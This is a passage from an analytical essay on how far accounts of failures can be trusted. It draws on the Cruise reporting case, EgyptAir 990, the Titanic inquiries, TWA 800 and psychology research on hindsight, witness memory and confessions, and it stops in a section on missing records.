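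- California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it saw only part of the video. All but one of Cruise's participants remember playing the full version over a bad connection, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter.
- Reporters saw a clip that ended before the dragging. Press staff also told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, and kept doing so after senior members of their team had learned that it moved again.

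The statement to reporters was close to literally true, since the car did stop for a moment, but anyone who read it would have believed that the car stayed there.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging, but he sent the draft for approval to the lawyer who had called the dragging the biggest issue. A week later he filed a second report, which also left out the dragging, and stated that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, filed on 3 November after GM had urged a fuller account. By then California had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

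Quinn Emanuel's lawyers attributed these failures to poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. They concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its incomplete reports (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). NHTSA said it had discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. Two months later Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

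The law firm and the prosecutors gave nearly the same account of who said what, including the failed video and the copy that Cruise sent that afternoon, but they differed over intent. Cruise's admission harmed the company but also spared it a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a confession that brought no benefit. Sending the full video is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the dragging secret from NHTSA, but easier to reconcile with wanting to keep it out of the written report.

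Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both GM and Cruise, but that its commissioned account quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and nothing from GM's (Smith (2024)). GM appears in it mainly as the party that pressed for a fuller report to NHTSA. Even so, Quinn Emanuel produced much more damaging detail about a client than BP's team had about its employer. Prosecutors counted the investigation, and Cruise's decision to publish it, in the company's favour, which gives other companies a reason to do the same.

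### What operators state and what they leave out

In all three cases, the operator's account was flawed mainly in what it left out and what it emphasized. The Soviet experts left out the rods, BP's team said little about management, and Cruise left the dragging out of two reports. Omitting a fact is a safer way to mislead than stating a false one, which a single document can expose. Someone has to know what to ask about to find an omission, and the author can later blame haste or a narrow reading of the question.

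Operators also get facts wrong. The Soviet experts told INSAG about a rule that did not exist, the Post Office denied that anyone could alter branch accounts from outside, and Tesla told its opponents that the car had never sent its crash data. In each case the operator held the records that would have shown the statement to be false. Readers can therefore trust an operator's account more on facts that outsiders could easily check, such as the time of an explosion, than on internal rules, data or knowledge.

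If the people who run a system don't mention a fault in their account of a failure, that is only weak evidence that there was no fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company whose product has a design fault would leave it out of its report 70 per cent of the time, and that a company whose product has no such fault would never report one. A report that doesn't mention a design fault then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for a fault, which lowers a 50 per cent suspicion to only 41 per cent. If an independent board would miss or omit the fault just 10 per cent of the time, the same omission in its report would lower that suspicion to 9 per cent.

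Nobody knows how often operators' accounts of their own failures are misleading. Famous cases are a fair guide to how such accounts mislead, but they are little help in estimating how often. Chernobyl, Deepwater Horizon and Cruise are well known partly because someone later contradicted the operator. Thousands of ordinary incident reports never get a second investigation, and many of them may be accurate.

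Research on annual reports avoids part of this problem because the researchers did not choose companies for their scandals. In *Attributions in the Board Room*, James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) examined how companies explained their results in letters to shareholders. Companies attributed bad results to outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they did good ones. This need not be dishonest, because managers plan for success and may sincerely credit the plan when results are good and look for whatever interfered when they are bad. Explaining a poor year also differs from explaining an explosion, and usually carries less legal risk.

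Gerald Salancik and James Meindl studied 18 companies over 18 years for *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (1984). They found that managers of companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more than managers of stable companies did. Salancik and Meindl interpreted this as a way of appearing to be in control. If they are right, a company can gain by blaming itself, particularly if it also announces a remedy. A company's admission should therefore count as a statement against interest only to the extent that the company loses more than it gains by making it.

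## Whether investigators agree

BP, Transocean and a presidential commission all investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout and assigned blame differently. Their interests may explain the disagreement, but the evidence may also have supported more than one conclusion. If the evidence is enough to establish why something failed, competent investigators who have the same evidence and nothing to gain should agree on the cause. Psychologists have tested this by giving people case files that differ in a single detail.

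### Knowing how it ended

For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short description of an obscure event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four ways it might have ended. He didn't tell one group the outcome, and he told each of four other groups of about 20 students that a different outcome had happened. All the students then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

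In Fischhoff's study, students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. Students who were given a false outcome also rated that outcome as more likely. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description people thought relevant. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still rated it too likely.

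These students were estimating probabilities rather than looking for causes, but an investigator who asks whether a crew should have foreseen an accident has to make the same kind of estimate.

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each, with the same care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anaesthetists judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Making a temporary injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent one temporary raised it by 28.

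Judging a decision by its outcome is called outcome bias. Some of the effect could be reasonable, because a reviewer who suspects the file is incomplete may take a worse injury as a sign of an unrecorded mistake. But a difference of about 30 points seems too large to explain that way, since the two versions described the same care.

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand advises investigators to ask whether another pilot with the same skill and experience could have made the same error. The question is useful, but the anaesthetists' ratings suggest that investigators' answers will depend partly on how bad the crash was. Hospitals can sometimes hide the outcome from reviewers, but nobody can hide the outcome of a famous air crash. Training may not be enough either. Abbott and Bramble, specialists from the FAA and the NTSB, warn in their presentation *Cognitive Biases and Other Challenges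 in Going Beyond Human Error* that hindsight bias is hard to overcome even for people who know about it.

### What investigators already believe

Investigators also bring opinions about the people and machines involved. Carla MacLean surveyed 169 Canadian investigators of workplace accidents for *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (2010). They typically had about 11 years' experience. They usually knew the workers, the job and the equipment before an investigation began, and most thought this helped them.

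MacLean, at the University of Victoria, then ran mock investigations with undergraduates and, separately, with professional investigators. Participants read that either the worker or the machine had a history of being unsafe. They studied a summary of an accident, chose what further information to seek and divided the cause among the possible factors, then did so again after seeing more evidence. The safety history biased both groups' judgments.

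Some participants also had a short training on tunnel vision, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The training explained how this habit can distort an investigation and asked participants to consider other explanations. It reduced tunnel vision in both groups, though a mock investigation cannot show whether the benefit would last through a real one that takes months.

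A machine that has failed before may well be more likely to have failed again, so investigators can reasonably let its safety history raise their prior odds. But it is a mistake to count that history twice, first in the prior odds and then by reading ambiguous evidence as confirmation. This is a real drawback of letting operators investigate themselves, because the inside knowledge that makes them quick also gives them suspects before they have looked at any evidence.

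### Sorting causes into categories

People who agree about what happened may still describe its causes differently. Many aviation analysts use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a standard list of human and organisational factors based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. An analyst reads an incident report and picks the categories that apply, from a pilot's slip to poor supervision. Organisations then count how often each category is picked to find their most common problems. This only works if different analysts would pick the same categories for the same report.

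The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which two analysts match, but they can match often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that two analysts each find inadequate supervision in 90 of 100 incidents. They would agree on about 82 by chance. If they agree on 86, kappa is only 0.04 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22.

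In 2001, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, who developed HFACS, reported a kappa of about 0.71 for commercial airline accidents, which most researchers would call good. Olsen and Shorrock's *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System* (2010) found much lower agreement with the Australian Defence Force's adapted version, in three studies at a military air traffic control unit. In the first, many people coded the same two incident reports. In the second, one person recoded a large set of reports that other analysts had coded. In the third, four people coded the same material twice, many months apart. Agreement was low in all three, for both the detailed items and the broad categories.

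The third result is the most awkward because people who disagree with their own earlier coding can't blame someone else's training or interests. The problem may be the categories. Two analysts can agree that a tired controller missed a call, but one may code it as fatigue and the other as staffing.

A 2015 review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell covered 14 articles and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and used a list closer to the original. Two of the three reviewers had invented the system, so they stood to gain from this conclusion, but their explanation fits the Australian result.

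High agreement would not prove the coding right, because analysts who work from the same report share its omissions. Investigators whose manuals assume the same type of accident model can also miss the same things, and all eight manuals that Lundberg and colleagues compared assumed the same type.

### EgyptAir 990

The American and Egyptian authorities disagreed far more sharply about EgyptAir flight 990, although they had the same flight recorders. On 31 October 1999 the Boeing 767, bound from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people aboard. Egypt was responsible for the investigation because the aircraft was registered there and had crashed in international waters. It handed the investigation to the NTSB but sent its own team to take part.

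The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) gives the recorded sequence. Gamil El Batouty, the relief first officer, took over the right-hand seat about 20 minutes into the flight, hours earlier than usual. At 1:48 a.m. the captain left for the toilet. El Batouty said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God," a phrase he would repeat ten times. About a minute later the autopilot disconnected. Eight seconds after that, the throttles moved to idle, and within another second the elevators, hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, pushed the aircraft into a steep dive.

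The captain came back 12 seconds into the dive, asking what was happening. The nose began to come up. Then the left elevator moved further up while the right one moved down, and the fuel levers for both engines went to cutoff. The captain asked whether El Batouty had shut down the engines and repeatedly told him to pull with him. The recorders lost power soon afterwards. Radar showed the aircraft climbing again from about 16,000 feet to 25,000 before it fell for the last time.

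The Egyptian authority accepted most of these readings. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* took much of its factual material from the NTSB's files, and agreed that someone had probably disconnected the autopilot by hand. The aviation journalist David Learmount, in *Pilot suicide or mechanical failure?*, wrote that the two interpretations met only on the aircraft's path. That is about right for interpretations, but it understates how much of the raw record both accepted. They parted over what produced it:

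| Recorded event | NTSB's explanation | Egyptian explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An unclear three-syllable sound before the dive | Unintelligible; the voice most resembled El Batouty's | Possibly "control it", perhaps from another person |
| The autopilot disconnects | El Batouty had no operational reason to do it | He may have noticed the control column moving oddly |
| The elevators push the nose down | El Batouty pushed the column forward | Two of the right elevator's three actuators may have jammed |
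| The elevators move in opposite directions | The two pilots were working against each other | The right elevator may have failed or broken away |

### Testing the elevators

The rival explanations predicted different elevator positions, so investigators could test them. They examined many possible faults and kept four whose effects might resemble part of the record. They reproduced these faults, each of which required two failures at once, on a 767 on the ground and calculated what each would have done in flight.

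With two jammed actuators, the right elevator should have gone to about 6 degrees nose-down and stayed near the limit set by the air pressure on it. Instead it went to about 3.8 degrees, and the left elevator went to 3.4. Both moved back up together when the captain returned, though a jammed elevator would not have responded to him. One version of a jam combined with a broken control cable matched the first few seconds, but not what followed.

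The Egyptian authority raised serious objections in a response that the NTSB attached to its report. The 6 degrees came from Boeing's calculations, and the authority read the same chart as showing a close match with a double jam for the first 13 seconds. Boeing's data had been validated only up to 91 per cent of the speed of sound, while the aircraft reached 99 per cent. But the first elevator movement happened at a lower speed, for which flight tests had confirmed the data. The NTSB calculated that a double jam would fit that movement only if the assumed air forces were wrong by about 79 per cent.

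Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the FAA and the NTSB also flew three of the failures in a simulator. A single pilot could recover from any of them, even after doing nothing for 20 seconds. This is weaker evidence than the elevator positions, because the simulator could not reproduce the near-weightlessness of the dive, and a pilot can fail to recover from a fault even when recovery is possible.

The physical damage gave Egypt's case little support. Egypt's team pointed to sheared rivets in the right elevator's linkages, because those rivets are designed to break if an actuator jams and a pilot pulls hard enough. But the rivets had sheared in every linkage that divers and salvage crews recovered, including two from the left elevator, which nobody thought had jammed. Like the residue on the Iowa's neighbouring projectiles, the sheared rivets on the left remove most of the evidence. Egypt could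 still point to two rivets on the right that had broken in a different direction from the others, and to one actuator with a sheared pin and a displaced spring. The NTSB could not tell whether the pin had sheared and the spring had moved before impact, but it found no marks of a jam and enough clearance to prevent one.

The timing of the hand controls also supports the NTSB's account. The throttles moved before the elevators did, and more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them. The captain said "shut the engines" about six seconds after the fuel levers had moved, so El Batouty was not obeying him. Egypt's third suggestion, that El Batouty dived to avoid another object, could explain why he moved the throttles so fast, but not why he didn't tell the captain about the object. The NTSB attributed the suspicious radar returns to interference. Egypt could not check this fully,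 because the US government refused 8 of its 18 requests for radar information on the grounds that the information was classified.

Together, the tests make El Batouty's control inputs a much better explanation than a double jam. The Egyptian authority called a double failure only a "plausible cause", but it was much more certain that El Batouty had not crashed the aircraft deliberately.

### What was in the pilot's mind

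The NTSB found that EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed because of relief first officer Gameel El Batouty's control inputs, but it did not determine why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority objected that investigators should not blame a deliberate act without identifying a motive. The lack of a known motive somewhat lowers the prior odds of a deliberate act, but investigators can establish who moved a control without knowing why.

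The Egyptian objections to the evidence about his state of mind are stronger. Early in the investigation, a translator translated his phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell. The corrected version is an everyday expression that Egyptians use when starting a task. Officials had discussed the recording in public before the correction, so some investigators may have begun with the kind of prior belief that MacLean gave her participants.

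The NTSB also relied on El Batouty's calm. In its draft, it compared the recording with those from other accidents and found no pilot who had shown so little surprise. The FBI's profile of Hartwig lacked this kind of comparison. The Egyptian team replied that the pilots in those recordings had colleagues beside them to talk to. The team also noted that the pitch of El Batouty's voice had risen 25 per cent above normal, against 29 per cent for the captain when he first asked what was happening. The captain's pitch later rose by up to 65 per cent. An Egyptian psychiatrist who listened to the whole tape thought El Batouty was behaving normally. None of this is a secure basis for saying what he intended.

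### What each state stood to lose

EgyptAir belonged to the Egyptian state, according to EBSCO, and the authority that disputed the NTSB's findings also regulated the airline. A deliberate crash by one of the airline's pilots would have embarrassed both. On the American side, a defect in the aircraft would have hurt Boeing, which made it, and the FAA, which had approved it. The NTSB is independent of both, but it used Boeing's simulator and much of Boeing's data.

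The two interests don't justify equal distrust. The NTSB had already blamed a faulty rudder valve for the crash of another Boeing, USAir flight 427, so it was evidently willing to publish findings that hurt the company. The Egyptian authority was defending its own state's airline. Its distrust was still useful, because it pressed for more tests and took the rivet problem directly to the FAA. Inspections then found more than 150 damaged rivets on other 767s, and the FAA issued two safety orders. The Egyptian team was right that the part needed attention, although it was probably wrong about what caused the crash.

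### Sequence, cause and motive

Evidence usually gets weaker from sequence to cause to motive, but agreement among investigators may not always fall in that order. Good evidence supports the drop from sequence to cause. Both EgyptAir reports accepted the recorder data but reached opposed conclusions about what caused the dive. US and Indonesian officials split in a similar way over SilkAir flight 185. After the Cruise crash, the company's lawyers and federal prosecutors agreed on who had said what but not on intent.

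The second step has less support. The two authorities were closer to agreeing on motive than on cause, since neither had established a motive, though Egypt went on to rule out a deliberate act. Investigators can also agree about causes for poor reasons, as those in the three Swedish hospital inquiries may have done. No experiment described here asked the same people to judge the sequence, cause and motive of one failure. The anaesthetists judged quality of care, and the HFACS coders sorted factors that someone else had already found.

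In the EgyptAir case, the evidence was useful even though the authorities disagreed, because the elevator tests made one explanation much less likely. Systems theorists are right that expectations shape findings, and they can fairly object that the NTSB's probable cause goes no further than the pilot's control inputs. But the states' interests explain this dispute better than different accident models do, since both sides described a simple chain of events, with one blaming a pilot and the other a part.

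Agreement is therefore most informative when the people who agree wanted different answers. Egypt had a strong motive to say that a double jam had caused the crash, but it admitted that it could not confirm one, which it blamed partly on a lack of reliable data from Boeing. That admission is stronger evidence than the same statement from Boeing would have been.

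## Conflicting and interested witnesses

Both governments could check recordings from EgyptAir 990, but the inquiries in Washington and London into the Titanic's sinking in April 1912 had to rely on survivors to learn how she went down. The survivors disagreed about whether she had broken in two. Both inquiries decided that she had sunk intact, and most people believed this until an expedition found the wreck in 1985, with the hull in two main pieces. Mengot and Woytowich (2009), in *The Break-up of Titanic*, take the discovery as confirmation that she broke near the surface.

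### Who said the ship broke

Wormstedt (2003), in *The Facts*, reviewed the survivors' testimony at both inquiries and counted 14 who said the ship broke, 4 who said she sank intact and 74 who didn't know or didn't say. The count is rough. One of the 14, the steward Edward Brown, thought the bow had fallen off but added "I might be wrong". One of the 4, Thomas Dillon, had no impression of a break but saw what he took for the after part come up and go down again. Still, the witnesses who described a break clearly outnumbered those who denied one.

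Two seamen, Edward Buley and Frank Evans, watched the ship from a lifeboat about 200 yards away. Both said that the forward part disappeared and the stern settled level on the water for about five minutes before sinking. Emily Ryerson, a first-class passenger in another boat, said the ship seemed to break "as if cut with a knife". Evans put the break between the third and fourth funnels, but others put it at the first funnel or behind the last.

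Charles Lightoller, the second officer and the most senior to survive, gave the firmest denial. He told the British inquiry that the reports were "utterly untrue" and that the ship "did not and could not have broken in two". Herbert Pitman, the third officer, agreed, and argued that a stern that had broken off would have stayed afloat. Both men were reasoning partly from their beliefs about ships. Hugh Woolner, a first-class passenger, also thought the ship had stayed whole, but Arthur Bright, a quartermaster in the same lifeboat, said it broke in two.

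Lord Mersey, the judge who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, heard 97 witnesses, according to its *Annex to the Report*. In its *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect*, he stated flatly that the ship did not break in two, citing only one answer from Lightoller. In the United States Senate Inquiry's *Abandoning Ship*, the senators acknowledged "many conflicting statements" but thought the "preponderance of evidence" was that she sank intact. By Wormstedt's count, their witnesses favoured a break by 9 to 3. The senators presumably gave the officers more weight, though they didn't explain why.

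In London, a lawyer openly deferred to Pitman's rank, telling him, "you were an officer, perhaps you can tell us." Officers did know more about ships, but they could not see a black hull any better than other witnesses could after its lights had gone out, and their knowledge gave them a reason to dismiss what others had seen. Mersey also had trouble accepting what witnesses described. He had heard "over and over again" that the stern righted itself, and he could not see how that was possible. It would be very strange in an intact ship, but a stern would do roughly that after losing its bow, so the reports he found hard to believe were good evidence that the ship had broken.

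The inquiries also failed to ask some witnesses about the sinking. Buley had described the break to the senators in detail, but he said nothing about the sinking when he testified in London.

### Honest error or interest

Wormstedt suspects that the officers were thinking of their careers with the White Star Line, which had most to lose if people thought its ships were badly built, but he admits there is no way of knowing. The motive was real, but it doesn't explain very well why the witnesses disagreed. Twelve of the 14 who described a break were crew who also had jobs to lose, while Woolner was a passenger with no obvious stake in the company.

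Lightoller's 1935 memoir, *Titanic and Other Ships*, is frank about his motives as a witness. In London, he wrote, "it was very necessary to keep one's hand on the whitewash brush". The Board of Trade had passed the ship as fit for sea and was also holding the inquiry into her loss. Lightoller did not want either the Board or the company to be blamed. When a lawyer tried to prove that the ship had carried too few seamen to man the boats, Lightoller thought the lawyer was right but found it "inadvisable to admit it". Asked how many men it took to launch a lifeboat, he replied that it depended on the weather, and got the lawyer to accept a wind so strong that nobody could have launched one.

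Lightoller admits in this passage to evasion about lifeboats and crew, but *The British inquiry into the Titanic sinking was a whitewash* (2019) treats it as an admission about the whole inquiry. In his memoir he still describes the ship standing on end and sliding under without breaking, although by then he had left White Star and resented its offhand goodbye. He probably believed what he had said about the hull, though a man who has sworn to something has a reason to stick to it. Interest has to be judged claim by claim, because a witness can be honestly wrong on one subject and knowingly evasive on another in the same testimony, as Lightoller probably was.

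Honest error and self-interest can't always be separated. The senators investigating the Titanic found that the lowest estimates for each lifeboat added up to far more people than the rescue ship had picked up. For boat 1, one survivor counted 10 people, the seaman in charge at least 21 and the officer who loaded it at least 25. Honest miscounting in the dark would explain some of this, but the men responsible for half-empty boats also had a reason to remember them as fuller.

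### How questions and conversations change memories

Investigators can lead honest witnesses into error by how they word a question. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other estimated just over 40 mph on average, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated about 32 mph.

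That could have been guessing to suit the question, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether there had been any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group remembered some, against 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed. The verb had apparently changed what some people remembered seeing, though most of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer.

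Other witnesses can influence a person's account more than the interviewer does. In *Memory Conformity*, Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed pairs of people a video of a young woman in an office. The two members of each pair saw the scene from different angles but thought they had watched the same video. Some details, including the moment she stole money, were visible in only one version. Some pairs then discussed the video before each person separately wrote down what had happened. Of those who had talked, 71 per cent reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner.

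These people had nothing at stake, and it was not foolish of them to trust a partner who seemed to have seen the same thing. But a reader of their statements would have found two people confirming the theft when only one had seen it.

### The streak of light over Long Island

Investigators of the TWA flight 800 crash faced nearly all of these problems at once. The Boeing 747, flying from New York to Paris, exploded and fell into the Atlantic off Long Island on the evening of 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. So many witnesses described a flare or firework before the fireball that the FBI began to suspect a missile.

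The NTSB's *Witness Group Study Report* (2000) analyses the FBI's summaries of its interviews. Of 736 witnesses, 599 saw a fireball and 258 a streak of light. Most of the 258 either first noticed the streak in mid-air or didn't mention where it began. Only 33 described its origin, and 18 of these put it at the surface of the land or sea.

Even these counts took a lot of judgment. At least two trained readers reviewed the file on each of 755 possible witnesses, and they disagreed on important points in 361 cases. Agents wrote the summaries in their own words, and nobody had asked the witnesses to check them. One file's list of suggested questions included how long "the missile" flew, which is much more leading than "smashed". Missile experts sat in on some interviews. Agents also interviewed married couples together and tended to write as if both spouses had seen the same things. One witness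 nearly 16 nautical miles away was recorded as describing "fissures" in the aircraft, which nobody could have seen from there.

The investigators did better when they took account of where each witness was and compared the reports with radar. David Mayer, who chaired the witness group, describes in his slides for the NTSB (Mayer, in *Witnesses*) a man at a bridge who thought he saw a cheap firework go up from the beach, a few houses away. He had misjudged the distance, but the direction he reported matched TWA 800's position when it exploded, and the fireball disappeared from his view near where the wreckage hit the water. A passenger on another airliner saw a flare and then an explosion, but radar showed that TWA 800 was outside his field of view when its fuel tank blew up, so the flare could not have been a missile hitting it.

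Witnesses would also have seen different things under the two explanations. In April 2000 the NTSB had observers watch missile launches in Florida from up to 14 miles away, and all of them saw a rapidly rising light. If a missile had hit the aircraft, witnesses should therefore have seen one fast streak, then a slower one as the crippled aircraft burned, then the fireball. In his slides, Mayer answers "No" to the question of whether they described anything like this. That is a little too strong, because his group's own study lists three witnesses who each reported two rising streaks. But three out of 258 is very few if all of them could have seen a missile.

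Mayer counted 56 of the 258 witnesses who said that the streak began at the surface or horizon, or rose nearly straight up. In its *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014), the NTSB conceded that such reports "cannot be readily explained" by the aircraft's calculated path, and suggested poor interviewing and errors of memory or perception as possible explanations. According to The Village Voice's *Still Bearing Witness*, the CIA had instead proposed that people saw the burning aircraft climb several thousand feet after the explosion.

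"Memory error" is a suspiciously convenient explanation because it could be used to dismiss any awkward witness. The NTSB was justified in using it here because its case didn't depend on the witnesses. The wreckage showed no damage typical of a missile, radar had recorded nothing flying towards the aircraft, and the fractures indicated an explosion inside the centre fuel tank. Without that evidence, 56 reports of a rising light would have deserved much more weight.

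The re-interviews are a weaker part of the case. One man told the FBI in July 1996 that a flare had risen from the ocean. Eleven months later he said it was 15 to 20 degrees above the horizon when he first saw it. The witness group attributed the change to careful questioning, and that may be right. But by then the CIA's analysts, who were working on an explanation that didn't involve a missile, had asked the FBI for more information about some witnesses, so the later questions could have been leading in the opposite direction, away from a missile. The NTSB did not get the witnesses' names until 21 months after the crash and decided against interviewing them again.

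### What a denial is worth

Unlike the people on the beach, someone whose own conduct is in question usually has something to gain from their story, and the likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Suppose an engineer may have left a valve open, and the odds that he did are even before anyone asks him. The figures here are invented.

Suppose a witness who closed a valve has a 95 per cent chance of saying so, and one who left it open has a 60 per cent chance of saying he closed it. If investigators start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that he closed it, his claim that he did raises that to only about 61 per cent, because its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. He is probably telling the truth, but his claim adds little evidence because he would probably have said the same thing either way.

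An admission, by contrast, is strong evidence because innocent people rarely make one. Suppose he would admit leaving the valve open 30 per cent of the time if he had done it, and 2 per cent of the time if he hadn't, perhaps because he was confused or protecting a colleague. The admission is 15 times as likely if he did it, so the probability that he was at fault rises to about 94 per cent. It would be equally strong evidence if the figures were 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent, because the ratio would be the same.

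Suppose ten engineers all say the valve was closed, and each is as likely as the first to say so whether or not it was. If they speak independently, their ratios multiply to about 99, and the probability that they are right is 99 per cent. But if they met beforehand and decided together what to say, all ten would say the valve was closed 95 per cent of the time if it was and 60 per cent of the time if it wasn't, so the ratio is still 1.6 and the probability is still 61 per cent.

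Investigators seldom know whether witnesses have conferred, and even a modest suspicion that they have makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If there is a one in five chance that ten witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, and they otherwise spoke independently, their unanimous account is only about 84 per cent likely to be true. Accounts can also match without any planning, since ten people may have the same employer to please, have read the same newspaper or, as in Gabbert's experiment, have sincerely absorbed one another's memories.

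Small disagreements can make a group of witnesses more believable. The 14 Titanic survivors who described the ship breaking apart had spent several days together on the rescue ship and could have influenced one another. But they came from 11 different lifeboats and put the break in different places, which is hard to explain if they had all borrowed one story. They agreed that the bow went down first and the stern settled back, and that part of their account proved reliable.

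### When an admission proves less

Courts have long given special treatment to statements against interest. American federal courts, for example, can admit such a statement from someone who isn't available to testify, on the theory that people don't usually say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true. The theory fails when the speaker has a stronger reason to confess than to deny.

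Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, had students type on a computer and warned them not to touch one key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. Of these students, 69 per cent signed a confession, and 28 per cent later told someone they thought was another student that they had caused the crash. Among those who had been typing fast and heard a planted witness claim to have seen them press the key, all signed.

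The students had little to lose, and any of them might have brushed a key without noticing. Their position was very different from a murder suspect's but fairly similar to that of an operator after an accident, who may not remember which switch he touched and may be told by a confident manager. If this kind of pressure raised the chance of an admission to 60 per cent for the guilty and 30 per cent for the innocent (invented figures again), the ratio would fall from 15 to 2, and an admission would support only a 67 per cent probability of guilt. The subpostmasters who pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge had a reason to confess whether or not they had taken the money.

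A small admission can mislead, because the speaker may be giving up something minor to protect something worse. Eyal Peer, Alessandro Acquisti and Shaul Shalvi (2014), in *"I Cheated, but Only a Little"*, studied people who could cheat for money and then had a chance to confess. Many confessed to only part of what they had done, and partial confessions were especially common among those who had cheated as much as possible. Partial confessions were more believable than no confession, as participants had expected.

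In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had admitted his own part and named someone else as the owner. The US Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not everything he says around them. Accident investigators could use the same rule. An operator's admission that he was slow to answer an alarm makes it more likely that he was slow, but not that the alarm was working.

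It also matters how much a witness risked by making an admission. When Lightoller wrote about the whitewash brush, 23 years had passed, regulators had conceded the point about lifeboats, and the story made him look loyal and quick-witted. His account is still good evidence that he had been evasive, since he had little reason to invent it. The same admission in 1912 could have ended his career and would have been far more useful to Mersey.

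### Interviewing witnesses

The best protection against conferring is to have each witness write an account alone, before talking to colleagues, managers or reporters. Writing early also helps people remember. In a 2009 study, Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher had some witnesses write a detailed account straight after watching a film. A week later, these witnesses remembered more than those who had written nothing. But speed alone isn't enough, since FBI agents interviewed more than 300 people within three days of the TWA crash and the news had already reached many of them.

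Interviewers should begin by asking for everything the witness remembers, without naming a cause, and base any specific questions on the witness's own words. In the cognitive interview, which Fisher developed with Edward Geiselman, the interviewer also asks the witness to picture the scene again, to include details that seem trivial, and to go through the events in more than one order. In their 1985 test, police officers using it got about 41 correct facts from each witness to a filmed crime, compared with 29 using their usual methods, with only about one more error per witness. It takes longer, which may be why busy investigators skip it.

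It helps to ask where a witness was standing and what was in the line of sight. After the TWA crash, a police inspector took witnesses back to the spots where they had seen the flare and measured its direction against a flagpole or a building. When the NTSB plotted eleven of these bearings, eight crossed one of the main areas of wreckage. A compass error of five degrees would move the line by most of a mile for a witness eight miles away, but the bearings were still far more useful than guesses at distance. Of two people who had stood together and were interviewed together, one put the flare 30 miles away and the other five or six.

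Recordings let other people check the questions as well as the answers. If the FBI had taped its interviews, the NTSB could have checked which witnesses said "missile" themselves and which had only heard the word from an agent.

With an interested witness, the interviewer should also hold back the documents until the witness has given a full account. The psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question students, some of whom had stolen a wallet in a staged theft. The trainees knew of evidence against each student, such as fingerprints. Those who had learned to ask about the facts first and reveal the evidence later judged 85 per cent of the students correctly, against 56 per cent for trainees who questioned in their own way. An innocent student tended to mention having been near the wallet, while a guilty one often denied it and then had to explain the fingerprints.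 The method works only if investigators have evidence the witness doesn't know about, and a company that writes its own incident report usually knows what is in the file.

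## Missing and damaged records

Investigators can hold documents back from a witness only if they have the documents. A missing record may be fair evidence against whoever should have kept it, depending on why it is missing and how often such records disappear when nobody has anything to hide.

### Why records go missing

Records are sometimes lost for reasons unrelated to the failure, as when computers overwrite old logs to save space or companies misplace files. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigating "shadow AI", the use by employees of AI tools their employer has not approved. The logs showing what left the company for an outside AI service are often gone before her team arrives. Clients have promised her logs, then reported three days later that they couldn't find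 them or had never stored them. Her firm sells help with such incidents, so she has a reason to stress the problem, but honest companies do lose logs.

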